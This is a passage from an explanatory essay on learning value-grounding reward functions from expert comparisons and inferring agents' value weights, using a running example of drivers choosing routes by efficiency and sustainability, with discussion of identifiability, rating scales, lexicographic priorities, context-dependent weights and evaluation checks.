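If the expert only names the more sustainable trip, the label is 0 or 1, which gives the order of the trips but not the size of the gap between them. For the two routes the label is 0, and the loss reduces to −log(1 − p). This loss keeps falling as the predicted gap widens, so no finite θ minimises it, as with the drivers who never took the city centre.

Chatbot developers train reward models with the same loss. People choose the better of two responses to a prompt, and the model learns a single score for how much people like a response. The score is not broken down by value, so a developer can't see how much of it comes from honesty and how much from politeness. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that even an unlimited number of yes/no choices is not enough to find the best chatbot. For example, one chatbot may correct a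 dangerous medical error while another improves the wording of two other answers. The second wins two comparisons out of three, although most people would consider the first far better.

The proof constructs two sets of preferences that agree on the better response to every prompt but weight the prompts differently. Both produce the same data, so any algorithm must return the same chatbot for both, and it will be wrong for one of them. The same argument applies to values. Doubling all the efficiency scores in the true grounding doesn't change the answer to any yes/no question about a single value, but it does change which route is recommended to a driver with weights of 2 and 1.

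Repeating the question can help if people's answers vary as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Skalse and colleagues show that the difference between two trips' scores can then be calculated from the share of people or occasions favouring each trip. If 31% of answers favour the city centre as the more sustainable trip, its score is 0.8 lower than the other trip's. Perfectly consistent answers are less informative because they are compatible with a gap of any size. Skalse and colleagues caution that this method depends on the exact form of the noise in the answers and on unlimited data.

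Whitfill and Slocum doubt both conditions. Most datasets contain one comparison for each pair of responses, so there is no share to calculate. Nearly everyone would also choose a response over the same response with a spelling mistake, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice, so the model would treat these improvements as equally large. *ResponseRank* (2025) therefore uses other signals of the strength of a preference, including how long people take to answer and how much they agree with each other. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mention the option of approximating y by aggregating the yes/no judgements of many agents.

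Ranking outcomes may not be enough, even with only one value. Suppose one road always scores −1.5 on sustainability, while another scores −1.0 or −2.2 with equal probability, depending on traffic. The three outcomes are easy to rank, but we need the distances between them to know that the first road is better on average (−1.5 against −1.6). An expert could compare such gambles directly. Skalse and colleagues prove that such comparisons determine the reward up to a positive multiplier and some potential shaping. But each value would have its own unknown multiplier, so we still wouldn't know how to trade one value off against another.

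### When two groundings are equivalent

A learned grounding does not need to reproduce the true scores. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call two groundings G and Ĝ equivalent over a set of trajectories if, for every set of weights w and every pair τ and τ′ in the set,

w · G(τ) ≥ w · G(τ′) exactly when w · Ĝ(τ) ≥ w · Ĝ(τ′)

Here w · G(τ) is the weighted total of the trip's scores. Since an agent may put all the weight on one value, equivalent groundings must agree on every value separately. They must also agree on every mixture of values, which is much harder to satisfy. In the running example, the preferred route must change at the same ratio of weights under an equivalent grounding as under the true one, 0.8/0.3 ≈ 2.67. The gaps between the routes could be 3 and 8, but not 3 and 5.

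### Exact labels recover totals up to a constant

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that the learned total reward of every trip in the data equals its true total plus a constant C, which is the same for all trips. The result holds if the labels are exact, the network can represent the true reward, training reaches the minimum of the loss, and a chain of comparisons connects any two trips in the data.

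1. For a single pair, the loss is smallest when p = y.
2. The true reward gives p = y for every pair at once. A reward that minimises the whole loss must therefore do so too.
3. Equal probabilities have equal log-odds, so R̂(τ) − R̂(τ′) = A(τ) − A(τ′) for every pair.
4. Rearranging gives R̂(τ) − A(τ) = R̂(τ′) − A(τ′), which means that both trips in a pair have the same error. Following the chain from pair to pair extends this error to every trip in the data.

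The chain is easy to break by accident. If one expert compares only trips in the north of the city and another only trips in the south, each group of trips gets its own constant. The learned function may then rank a northern trip above a southern one without any comparison to support it. One comparison between a northern trip and a southern one would fix this.

The proposition concerns only the totals of trips, so comparing whole trips between the same two places can't detect potential shaping, but comparing parts of trips can. In the earlier example, comparing the city route's first two segments gives a label of 0.599 under the true scores (−0.5 and −0.9) and 0.870 under the shaped scores (+0.5 and −1.4). Skalse and colleagues prove that exact Bradley-Terry probabilities for comparisons between all possible fragments, including an empty one, determine the reward of every possible step. A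 graded label gives the same number as such a probability, so their result suggests asking experts to compare stretches of road as well as whole trips.

### One scale for all the values

Proposition 2 identifies changes to a grounding that do no harm. Suppose that for every trip

G(τ) = b · Ĝ(τ) + K

where b is a single positive number and K is a list with one constant for each value. Then G and Ĝ are equivalent. To see why, take any weights w and subtract the weighted total of one trip from that of another. The constants cancel:

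w · G(τ) − w · G(τ′) = b · (w · Ĝ(τ) − w · Ĝ(τ′))

Since b is positive, both sides have the same sign, and the two groundings rank the trips the same way.

For example, we can multiply all the scores by 10, then subtract 3 from each efficiency score and add 5 to each sustainability score. With weights of 2 and 1, the totals become −57 for the city centre and −55 for the highway. The highway is still ahead, and its lead has grown from 0.2 to 2.

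By Proposition 1, exact labels determine each value's reward at the correct scale, up to an added constant that can differ between values. Proposition 2 shows that these constants are harmless, so the learned grounding is equivalent to the true one over the trips in the data. Whitfill and Slocum prove a similar result for chatbots, with prompts in place of values. The converse also holds in their setting, so two reward functions rank all chatbots the same way only if they differ by one common multiplier and a separate shift for each prompt.

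The weak point is the assumption that the values share a common scale. Doubling only the efficiency scores makes the city centre route win, as changing the unit of time did earlier. The recommended route now changes at a ratio of 0.8/0.6 ≈ 1.33 instead of 2.67, so every driver whose ratio lies between these numbers gets the wrong recommendation. Testing each value separately would not reveal the error, because the scores for each value still rank all the trips correctly.

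Differences between experts are enough to cause it. Brown and colleagues multiply every score in the Bradley-Terry formula by β, a number expressing their confidence in the preference labels. The learner can infer only the product of β and the reward from the data. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues in effect set β to 1 for every value. If the efficiency expert gives more emphatic labels than this setting implies, and labels a lead of 0.3 as 0.646 instead of 0.574, the learner will infer a lead of 0.6.

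In their simulations, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues computed the labels from the true rewards, so this could not happen. They also built the scale into the networks. In the road simulation, they divided each feature by its total on the most costly path and required the network's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. The network therefore could not learn twice the true score. In the firefighter simulation, they kept the network's output between −1 and 1, the same range as the true rewards. Researchers working with people would have to choose such units themselves, and a unit based on the most costly path changes with the map.

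The effect of a wrong scale depends on where an agent's weights come from. Suppose the learned efficiency scores are twice too large, and a second algorithm uses them to infer the driver's weights from her choices. It can explain all her choices with weights of 1 and 1 instead of 2 and 1, since the totals are again −5.6 and −5.4. Its predictions are correct, but the equal weights wrongly imply that she cares equally about both values. If the weights come from a questionnaire or a different grounding, they don't compensate for the error, and the recommendations are wrong too.

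### How many trips are enough

Propositions 1 and 2 apply only to trips in the data. Proposition 3 extends the result to all trips when the reward is a weighted sum of p features. It requires comparisons among p + 1 trips whose matrix Φ has rank p + 1. Each row of Φ contains one trip's feature totals followed by a 1, and the rank condition means that no row is a linear combination of the others. With exact labels, the learned reward then equals the true reward for every state and action, with no constant offset.

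The proof starts from Proposition 1. Let δ be the vector of errors in the learned weights. The dot product of δ and a trip's feature totals must equal the same constant C for all p + 1 trips. Together, these p + 1 equations are Φ · (δ, −C) = 0. Because Φ is square and has full rank, only the zero vector solves this equation, so δ and C are both zero.

Suppose the sustainability reward is θ₁ times the travel time plus θ₂ times the fuel, and the true weights are 0 and −1. The label 0.310 for the two routes gives one equation, −0.3θ₁ + 0.8θ₂ = −0.8. The true weights satisfy it, but so do weights of about 2.67 and 0, which would reward longer travel times and ignore fuel. A third trip takes 3.0 units of time and burns 1.0 of fuel. Comparing it with the highway gives a label of 0.450 and a second equation, −0.9θ₁ + 0.2θ₂ = −0.2. Only the true weights satisfy both equations.

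The third trip has to add a new equation. A trip that takes 2.4 units of time and burns 0.4 of fuel would only repeat the first equation, because it differs from the highway trip exactly as the highway trip differs from the city centre trip. The three trips would lie on a straight line on a graph of time against fuel.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that nobody knows beforehand whether the reward is linear or which trips to choose, so real datasets must be much larger. Four trips could suffice in theory for the three features in their road simulation, but they used 7,000 comparisons.

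The rank condition can also fail no matter how many trips there are. In the firefighter simulation, every trajectory lasts 50 steps, and the features are one-hot codes, which represent a category as zeros and a single 1. The five levels of fire intensity, for instance, become five features, and exactly one of them is 1 at each step. Over 50 steps, these five features always add up to 50. The column of ones in Φ is therefore 1/50 of the sum of their columns, so Φ cannot have full rank.

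As a result, the comparisons can't reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward of every step. Adding 0.1 per step raises every trajectory's total by 5 and changes no label. If later missions differ in length, the constant can reverse their order, as it did for the routes with three and five segments. Comparisons between trajectories of different lengths would remove the ambiguity. In the simulation, the network's limited output range probably removes it instead, because the true rewards already reach both −1 and 1, and adding a constant would push some of them out of range.

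### Ratings in place of exact labels

Few people could look at two routes and answer 0.574. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that people could rate how well each trip serves the value on a scale from 1 to some maximum, and that researchers could then put the ratings into the formula in place of the alignments:

y = exp(rating of τ) / (exp(rating of τ) + exp(rating of τ′))

With whole-number ratings, the smallest difference other than a tie is one point, which gives a label of 0.731. A five-point scale allows only three higher labels, 0.881, 0.953 and 0.982. If one point corresponds to one unit of alignment, the routes' efficiency scores of −1.8 and −2.1 get the same rating, and the city centre's advantage disappears. A driver who weighs efficiency three times as heavily as sustainability would then be sent along the highway, although the centre is slightly better for her. Proposition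 2 permits dividing all the ratings by the same number, which makes the steps smaller but cannot recover differences the raters didn't record.

Raters may also adapt the scale to each value. Suppose the available trips differ by at most 0.4 in efficiency and at most 1.6 in sustainability, and a rater uses all five points for each value. The two routes are then 3 points apart on efficiency and 2 points apart on sustainability. With weights of 2 and 1, the city centre route wins by 4 points when it should lose, even though the rater has ranked every trip correctly and used the scale as most people would.

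Recent research on learning from ratings does not solve this problem, because its methods use ratings to learn only one overall reward. *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the method of White and colleagues (2024), which rescales the predicted totals in a batch so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then divides this range into bands so that each holds as many trajectories as people placed in the corresponding rating class. Applying this method to each value separately would give all values the same spread, whatever their true differences. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) treats ratings as quantities and fits them by regression, on the grounds that sorting them into classes can lose information.

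In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) instead use ratings only to order trajectories. Their algorithm picks one trajectory from each rating class, ranks the trajectories by predicted total reward and adjusts the reward until the ranks match the ratings. They show that White and colleagues' loss can exclude the true reward because it pulls all the trajectories in a class towards the middle of their band. Their own loss allows exactly those rewards that place higher-rated trajectories above lower-rated ones. They also prove that narrowing this set further requires extra assumptions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' formula narrows it by assuming that one point means the same amount everywhere on the scale and for every value.

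There is fairly encouraging evidence that people can provide ratings. Kharyal and colleagues asked participants to rate the behaviour of simulated robots in two tasks. They reported a low mental workload, and the new algorithm outperformed White and colleagues' method, although results varied greatly between participants. Kharyal and colleagues also cite research showing that people's standards shift over time, so a trip that earns a 4 early on may later earn a 3. Rating both trips in a pair together should limit this effect, since the formula uses only the difference between their ratings. However, these participants judged overall performance in a robot task, and their low workload does not show that they would rate two different values on the same scale.

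Experts could instead state y directly, perhaps with a slider, but their answers would have to be consistent. An expert who gives trip A 0.69 against B, and B 0.69 against C, must give A about 0.83 against C, because the two inferred differences of 0.8 add up to 1.6. If she answers 0.69 again, no alignment function fits all three labels. Small errors also matter more near the ends of the scale. Changing a label from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the inferred difference by 0.04, while changing it from 0.99 to 0.999 changes it by 2.3. Researchers would therefore do better to ask about trips that are fairly similar in alignment.

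Whitfill and Slocum consider ordinary rating scales unsuitable for measuring differences, since 5 out of 5 is not five times as good as 1 out of 5. Instead, they asked five people how much they would pay to replace one chatbot response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. The raters said this took 6–10% longer than a yes/no choice. In a separate experiment with 401 cases, training on such amounts selected the chatbot that the rater preferred overall 90% of the time, compared with 83% for yes/no labels. Nobody actually paid, so the amounts may differ from what people would spend.

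Measuring values in money would put them all on one scale, but it wouldn't suit grounding, because the amount a driver would pay for a more sustainable trip depends both on how much more sustainable it is and on how much she cares. A driver indifferent to the environment would pay nothing extra for the highway, even if she knew exactly how much fuel it saves.

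## Inferring an agent's priorities, and how context changes them

A grounding function gives every driver in a city the same scores for efficiency and sustainability, but it doesn't show how much a particular driver cares about each. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues infer this from the driver's own trips. They conjecture that such data are relatively easy to obtain, whereas learning the grounding requires human experts' time.

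### Fitting weights to observed trips

Value system identification keeps the learned reward for each value fixed and gives each value one adjustable weight. The agent's reward is then

R_j(s,a) = w₁ R_v₁(s,a) + … + w_m R_v_m(s,a)

The algorithm is the maximum-entropy procedure described earlier, with the weights in place of a neural network's parameters. It adjusts the weights until the resulting policy takes each action in each state about as often as the agent does. The derivative of R_j with respect to a weight is just the reward for that value, so the direction of improvement has a simple form:

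∂L/∂wᵢ = (the agent's average alignment with vᵢ) − (the average that the current weights predict)

Suppose both weights start at 1. The highway's total is then 0.5 higher than the city centre's, and the model predicts that the driver takes the highway on 62% of trips. If she takes it on 70%, her trips are more sustainable and less efficient than predicted. The gradient is 0.062 for sustainability and −0.023 for efficiency, so the algorithm raises the weight of sustainability and lowers that of efficiency.

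The ratio between the weights represents the driver's priorities, and their size represents how consistently she acts on them. Weights of 2 and 1 predict that she takes the highway on 55% of trips, and weights of 20 and 10 predict 88%, but both pairs rank all trips in the same order. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that we can therefore rescale any weights to add up to 1, which turns 2 and 1 into 2/3 and 1/3.

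### What a choice of route reveals

Let p be efficiency's share of the weight, so that sustainability's share is 1 − p. A driver who always takes the route with the higher total chooses route 2, the highway, when

−2.1p − 1.2(1 − p) > −1.8p − 2.0(1 − p)

This simplifies to 0.8(1 − p) > 0.3p, or p < 8/11 (about 0.73). Her choice of route 2 therefore shows only that efficiency's share is below 8/11. The driver in the running example, whose share for efficiency is 2/3, takes route 2, but so does someone who cares only about fuel. Watching them repeat the journey would not distinguish them.

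Other journeys can narrow the range. Suppose the faster route between two other places is ahead by 0.5 on efficiency and behind by 0.6 on sustainability. A driver takes it if 0.5p > 0.6(1 − p), so p must be above 6/11 (about 0.55). If she takes this route but chooses route 2 on the original journey, her share must be between 6/11 and 8/11. A road network has a limited number of routes, so a range usually remains however many trips she makes. Any share in this range reproduces her choices on the existing roads, but two such shares could lead to different recommendations once the city builds a new road.

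A route that is better on both values gives no evidence about a driver's priorities, because every driver who gives both values positive weight takes it. Informative choices are therefore rare when two values usually favour the same roads, and in experiments with simulated drivers, the inferred weights of such values were confused with each other.

### Balanced options that no weights select

All of this assumes that the agent combines values by adding them up. Consider three options with these scores on two values:

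| Option | Value 1 | Value 2 | Total with shares p and 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −9 | 8p − 9 |
| B | −9 | −1 | −8p − 1 |
| C | −6 | −6 | −6 |

The totals of A and B always average −5, so at least one of them is −5 or higher and beats C. No weights make C the best option, although neither A nor B beats it on both values. A person could still reasonably prefer C to avoid a very bad result on either value.

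If she always chooses C, the algorithm describes her badly. The best fit with non-negative weights sets both weights to 0, which predicts C a third of the time and implies that she cares about neither value. If the weights must add up to 1, the best fit predicts C only 16% of the time. Negative weights would fit her choices perfectly, but they would imply that she opposes both values.

The problem is less serious when choices repeat. Alternating between A and B averages −5 on each value, which is better than C on both, so someone who only cares about long-run averages has no reason to choose C. But a patient choosing a single operation can't alternate. A compromise that scored −4 on each value would win under equal weights. The weighted sum misses only those compromises that a mixture of more extreme options can beat.

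Vamplew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, warn more generally that a single numerical reward may be inadequate when values conflict. The obvious alternative is a non-linear rule, such as scoring each option by whichever value it does worse on. That rule would select C, which scores −6, over A and B, which both score −9.

However, non-linear rules make planning harder. Suppose that trip X has two segments with scores of (−1, 0) and (0, −1), while both segments of trip Y score (−0.8, −0.8). The totals are (−1, −1) for X and (−1.6, −1.6) for Y, so X is better under the worse-value rule. But if a planner applies the rule to each segment and adds the results, X gets −2 and Y gets −1.6, so it wrongly chooses Y. To avoid this, the planner must keep a running total for each value, which adds many states to the problem. A weighted sum doesn't need these extra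 states, because both calculations give the same result.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that their linear assumption is strict. They suggest that a neural network could combine the values more flexibly, but expect the result to be much harder to interpret. With a weighted sum, anyone can inspect the weights and compare drivers who share a grounding. The sum also lets one value compensate for another, as when a large saving in fuel makes up for a slightly slower trip. This makes the linear assumption a good fit for route choice, where people plausibly trade time against fuel, but harder to defend for decisions in which people insist on a minimum for each value.

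One small experiment favours flexible trade-offs over minimum requirements. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, a forum post, describes a toy problem called BreakableBottles, in which an agent has to balance performance against avoiding harm. The agent solved it more quickly with a cautious but flexible trade-off than with a rule that required a certain amount of alignment before considering performance. The result provides no evidence about how people combine their values, because it only concerns how quickly software solves a problem.

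The model also cannot represent anyone who wants less of a value, since the lowest weight is 0. Osman and d'Inverno allow negative importance. They point to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose rating scale runs from −1, for a value the person opposes, to 7.

### Strict priorities and duties

Some people rank their values strictly and use a less important value only to break ties. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) proves that in any finite environment, some set of positive weights makes the best policy under a strict order also optimal for a weighted sum of the values. This holds even though a large enough gain on a minor value can outweigh a loss on a major one in a weighted sum.

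The proof starts with two values. For every policy that falls short on the more important value, it takes the ratio of the gain on the less important value to the loss on the more important one. In a finite environment, this ratio has a maximum. If the weight of the more important value is above that maximum, the gain never makes up for the loss. The proof then adds further values one at a time.

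Their example has four actions and three values. The table lists the values from most to least important and the actions from best to worst under the strict order.

| Action | Scores | Total with weights 100, 10, 1 | Total with weights 4, 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 4, 3 | 843 | 47 |
| 2 | 8, 1, −2 | 808 | 33 |
| 3 | 2, 5, 3 | 253 | 26 |
| 4 | −1, 5, 4 | −46 | 15 |

Both the larger weights and the modest weights of 4, 3 and 1 reproduce the strict order here, but the guarantee holds only for a fixed environment. If we add a fifth action that scores 6, 20 and 0, the modest weights give it 84 points and rank it first, although the strict order still requires action 1. The larger weights give the new action 800 points and keep action 1 ahead, but they would also fail if the new action scored 30 instead of 20 on the second value. Weights inferred from a person with strict priorities may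 therefore predict her choices well until she meets an option that scores unusually high on a lower-priority value.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues start from a known, strict order of values instead of inferring one. Their algorithm computes the policies that are optimal for some set of positive weights, picks the one that this order ranks highest, and finds weights that make it optimal. It looks for the smallest weights that do this because they assume that the designer gives something up to reward ethical behaviour. In their tests, it handled up to seven objectives and almost a million states in under five hours, but the computing time grew exponentially with the number of values.

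Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, apply this approach to a simulated autonomous car with three values: safety, comfort and achievement, which stands for the car's own objective. The car learns different behaviour depending on how the designer ranks the values. Ranking values may be easier than weighting them for a designer who can say that safety comes first but not by how much. The method still converts the ranking into a weighted sum before the car starts learning. By contrast, *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards* presents an algorithm that learns with ranked objectives, and proves a limit on how far it falls short of the best possible strategy.

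Duties that allow no trade-off are harder to represent. Suppose a driver refuses on principle to drive past a school, and the largest time saving she has ever turned down is 20 minutes. Her trips show only that the penalty for passing the school is worth more than 20 minutes to her, so the model might still recommend the school route when it saves 30. A modeller who knows about the duty can remove the forbidden actions from the available choices, but then he has written the rule by hand. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mention research on learning duties from people's preferences between actions, but object that the resulting principles may not correspond to human values and that this research assumes everyone has the same preferences.

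### A change of meaning or a change of weight

A driver may prefer the fastest route on the motorway but care more about sustainability in a densely populated district. The weights w she gives these values change with the context, but sustainability still means burning less fuel. The two uHelp communities, however, disagree about what fairness means. One understands it as balanced give and take and the other as an equal workload, so they have different alignment functions A_v and the same behaviour gets a different fairness score in each.

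Choices alone can't always distinguish these cases, because the total depends only on the product of weight and score. Suppose drivers start to avoid a polluted street in a dense district. They may now count the residents' exposure to fumes as part of sustainability, so the street scores −2 instead of −1. Or the score may still be −1, but the drivers give sustainability twice the weight. Either way, the street contributes −2 to the total and the drivers choose the same routes. Experts could find out which had changed by comparing the same trips on sustainability alone, once for each district. Their labels would differ between districts if the meaning had changed, but not if only the weight had.

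A change in a value's meaning is easier to detect when it reverses the order of options. If a community once favoured members who offer as much help as they request, and now favours an even distribution of tasks, changing the weight on the old fairness score will not reproduce its new choices.

### Value taxonomies

Osman and d'Inverno represent changes of meaning with a value taxonomy, the branching diagram introduced earlier. Formally, it is a triple V = (N, E, I), where N is the set of nodes, E is the set of links between them, and I gives nodes an importance, here a number from −1 to 1. A node can have several parents, so "equal treatment" can belong to both social justice and equality.

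A parent node's importance must be some average of its children's importance. People find it difficult to rate every node, so an algorithm fills in the missing ratings from the ones they provide.

To adapt a taxonomy to a context, people keep the diagram and change the importance of its nodes. The fairness diagram has three properties with definitions:

- p₁: a member's requests for help are in proportion to her offers
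- p₂: her requests are in proportion to the number of times others chose her to help
- p₃: the volunteers share the tasks equally

For the community that supports older people, p₁ and p₂ have an importance of 0 and p₃ has 0.9. The community of single mothers later adopted part of this view, with an importance of 0.8 for p₁, 0 for p₂ and 0.7 for p₃.

A community's alignment with fairness is the average, over the properties in use, of each property's importance times its satisfaction. If p₁ has importance 1 and satisfaction 0.5, and p₃ has importance 0.5 and satisfaction 0.9, the score is (0.5 + 0.45)/2 = 0.475. Even if both properties were fully satisfied, the score would be only 0.75, because the formula divides by the number of properties and not by their total importance. Scores therefore can't be compared directly between contexts with different importance values.

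The taxonomy also shows that the boundary between meaning and weight depends partly on the modeller. The communities disagree about what fairness means, but one level down they define p₁ and p₃ the same way and only weight them differently. A modeller who listed "balanced give and take" and "equal workload" as separate values could describe both communities with one grounding function, but would have to list more values and collect more comparisons.

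The discussions with the uHelp communities were real, but Osman and d'Inverno illustrate the calculations with invented numbers and do not test whether the scores match people's judgements. Their formula for p₁ also appears to be mistaken, because it requires the ratio of requests to offers to be greater than 1, which would reward members who ask for more help than they offer. Such errors make learned groundings attractive, though a reader can at least notice them in a written formula.

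### Weights that depend on the context

Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025), in *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, propose learning how weights vary with context. A context c has features of its own, such as whether a trip is for business or leisure. The agent's score for an option e is

A_j(c, e) = W_j(c) · G_V(e)

W_j(c) is the agent's list of weights in that context, each between 0 and 1 and together adding up to 1. The grounding G_V doesn't depend on c or on the agent, so everyone shares the same meanings in every context.

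For example, a driver might have weights of 0.8 for efficiency and 0.2 for sustainability on business trips, and 0.4 and 0.6 on leisure trips. The city-centre route then scores higher on business trips (−1.84 against −1.92), and the highway scores higher on leisure trips (−1.56 against −1.92). If half her trips are for business, a learner that ignores context observes her taking each route equally often. It therefore settles on the efficiency weight at which the routes tie, 8/11, which does not match her priorities in either context.

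The proposed system has two parts. One computes the grounding from the features of the options, and the other computes the agent's weights from the features of the context. The first learns from experts, who compare options on one value at a time, and the second learns from the agent, who compares options overall in a stated context. The grounding has to fit the experts' comparisons as well as possible before the weights are fitted to the agent's. Without this order of priority, the system could distort the meaning of sustainability to explain one driver's habits. For practical training, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest minimising the sum of the two errors, with the error on the experts' data multiplied by a factor λ. This only discourages such distortion, and a small λ would still allow some.

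A flexible model could also give a driver different priorities at 9:00 and 9:01. The recommendation is therefore to limit the number of contexts that change the weights, for example by grouping similar contexts or using readable rules. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead varies the weights between groups of agents, and the groups again share a grounding.

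Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose the architecture in a three-page extended abstract and leave its implementation and evaluation to future work. They have tested weights that stay the same in every context, but weights that change with context have only a formal representation. The architecture doesn't yet cover meanings that depend on the context or the agent, so it can't represent the disagreement about fairness unless the modeller splits fairness into separate values.

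A driver may pass through several contexts on a single trip. If the context depends only on the current road segment, the weighted reward for each segment is still an ordinary reward, and standard planning methods apply. But the total efficiency and sustainability of a trip no longer determine its score. If two trips took the same time and burned the same amount of fuel, the one that burned more of it in the dense district would score lower. Varying the weights by context makes the model more flexible while keeping it readable. Option C still loses in every context, because it loses under every set of weights.

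### When a feature only happened to accompany a value

A grounding can also fail in a new setting even if neither the meaning nor the weights have changed. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that a learner may wrongly link a feature to a value because the two happened to occur together in the data, though they do not test this.

Suppose sustainability depends only on fuel, and on every trip in the training city the fuel burned is exactly twice the travel time. The learner uses the reward −a × fuel − b × time. Every pair of weights with a + b/2 = 1 then fits all the experts' labels perfectly. The true weights are a = 1 and b = 0, but a = 0 and b = 2, which ignore fuel, fit equally well. If training starts with both weights at 0, every update raises a by twice as much as b, and the learner ends with a = 0.8 and b = 0.4.

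In a hilly city, a steep road takes 0.5 units of time and 2.0 units of fuel, while a flat road takes 0.8 units of time and 1.0 units of fuel.

| Weights | Steep road | Flat road | Flat road's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True (a = 1, b = 0) | −2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Learned (a = 0.8, b = 0.4) | −1.8 | −1.12 | 0.68 |
| Time only (a = 0, b = 2) | −1.0 | −1.6 | −0.6 |

The time-only weights rank the roads wrongly on sustainability. The learned weights rank them correctly but put the flat road's lead at 0.68 instead of 1.0. For a driver who weighs efficiency three times as heavily as sustainability, the steep road's lead of 0.3 on efficiency is worth 0.9. She should take the flat road, since 0.9 is less than 1.0, but the learned weights favour the steep road because 0.9 is more than 0.68.

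Testing on more trips in the training city would not expose the error, because fuel and time keep the same ratio there and all three pairs of weights give identical scores. More comparisons from that city would not help either, because the column for fuel is always twice the column for time, so the data fail the rank condition of Proposition 3. The tank detector in Soares's parable makes the same mistake, with brightness in place of travel time.

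The remedy is to include trips on which the features vary separately, such as the two roads in the hilly city. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues recommend collecting trajectories that are relevant and sufficient to describe the task, and exploring active learning, in which the algorithm chooses which comparisons to request. A designer who already knows that travel time is not part of what sustainability means could also leave it out of the features for that value. If the training city has no trips that separate fuel from time, the missing comparisons have to come from another city or from invented trips that experts judge on paper.

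## How a learned value function is checked against behaviour

A learned function reproduces behaviour if it leads to the choices the demonstrators made. It recovers a value if it also scores other options correctly, including those that nobody chose or that do not exist yet. The time-only weights for the hilly city reproduced behaviour in the training city without recovering sustainability. Many available checks test only whether a function reproduces behaviour. A grounding function has to recover the value, because agents will combine its scores in ways that no demonstrator did.

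### A wrong score that fits every choice

Suppose carbon dioxide and noise count equally towards sustainability in a city, so a trip's true score is −(carbon + noise). A learning algorithm has instead learned the score −(carbon + 0.2 × noise). Experts trying to drive sustainably have made two journeys, choosing between two roads on each.

| Journey | Road | Carbon | Noise | True score | Learned score |
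|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North road (chosen) | 2 | 1 | −3 | −2.2 |
| 1 | South road | 4 | 2 | −6 | −4.4 |
| 2 | Canal road (chosen) | 3 | 2 | −5 | −3.4 |
| 2 | Bridge | 4 | 3 | −7 | −4.6 |
| 1 | Elevated road (opens later) | 1 | 3 | −4 | −1.6 |

The learned function picks the same road as the experts on both journeys and ranks all four roads in the right order. Then the city opens an elevated road for journey 1 that saves fuel but is loud. The experts would stay on the north road, but the learned function recommends the elevated one. On the original roads, less carbon always came with less noise, so the experts never had to trade one against the other.

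### Checks on the trips a policy produces

The weakest check compares averages. A policy's average alignment with a value v is

Ā_v(π) = Σ μ_π(s,a) · R_v(s,a)

where μ_π is the policy's visitation count and the sum runs over all states and actions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues estimate it by sampling 1,000 trajectories from the demonstrator's policy and 1,000 from the learned one, then scoring both sets with the true rewards. Outside a simulation, researchers would need a measured quantity such as fuel in place of the true reward. If they used the learned reward, any error in it would affect both averages.

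Very different sets of trips can have the same average scores. In the running example, drivers who split their trips equally between the city centre and the highway average −1.95 on efficiency and −1.6 on sustainability. A policy that always takes a third road with these scores would pass a check that compares averages, even though no driver ever took that road.

Comparing the visitation counts directly would expose that policy. The measure is the average absolute difference between the learned policy's counts, μ̂, and the demonstrator's counts, μ:

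TVC = (1/|S × A|) Σ |μ̂(s,a) − μ(s,a)|

Here |S × A| is the number of state-action pairs. The check needs demonstrations and a model of the road network. It is stricter than comparing averages, because identical counts guarantee identical average alignment with every value. But the difference is zero for any error that leaves the best route unchanged, such as the wrong sustainability score on the original roads.

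The size of the map also affects the result. Suppose the demonstrators take the highway on 90% of trips and the learned policy takes it on 69%. If there are only two routes, the average difference per action is 0.21. If the map contains another 998 actions that nobody takes, the same error gives an average of 0.00042. A small difference in visitation counts is therefore meaningful only when compared with other results on the same map.

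### Checks on rankings

Researchers can instead test the scores on pairs of trips that they kept out of the training data. For each pair, the true and the learned function both classify the first trip as better than, worse than or tied with the second. The result is

accuracy = (pairs that both functions classify the same way) / (all held-out pairs)

Two trips count as tied if their scores differ by no more than a tolerance ε. Without this tolerance, a tiny error could reverse a near tie and count as a full mistake. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used 1,000 random pairs and an ε of 0.04, which affected fewer than 7% of the comparisons. The tolerance is in the same units as the scores, so both functions must be on the same scale. Dividing all the learned scores by ten leaves the grounding equivalent to the true one, but it shrinks the city centre's lead on efficiency from 0.3 to 0.03, which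 counts as a tie.

When the behaviour comes from people, the correct answers have to come from new expert judgements. Collecting these takes more work than recording trips, but it can expose errors among options that nobody would choose. In one of the road simulations, the learned policy matched a driver's visitation counts exactly, but the learned scores put about 5% of random pairs in the wrong order. The result still depends on which pairs the check includes. For example, the wrong sustainability score would order all six pairs of original roads correctly.

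For a grounding function, researchers can repeat the test with many sets of weights. For each set w, they compare the ranking by w · G with the ranking by w · Ĝ, which checks on a sample whether the two groundings meet the definition of equivalence. This can reveal errors of scale between values, such as the doubled efficiency scores discussed earlier. With that error, the recommended route in the running example switches when efficiency reaches 57% of the weight, although it should switch at 73%.

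Varying the weights in steps of 20 percentage points would include 60% and reveal the error. Steps of 25 points would go from 50% to 75% and miss it on this pair of routes, although other pairs might reveal it.

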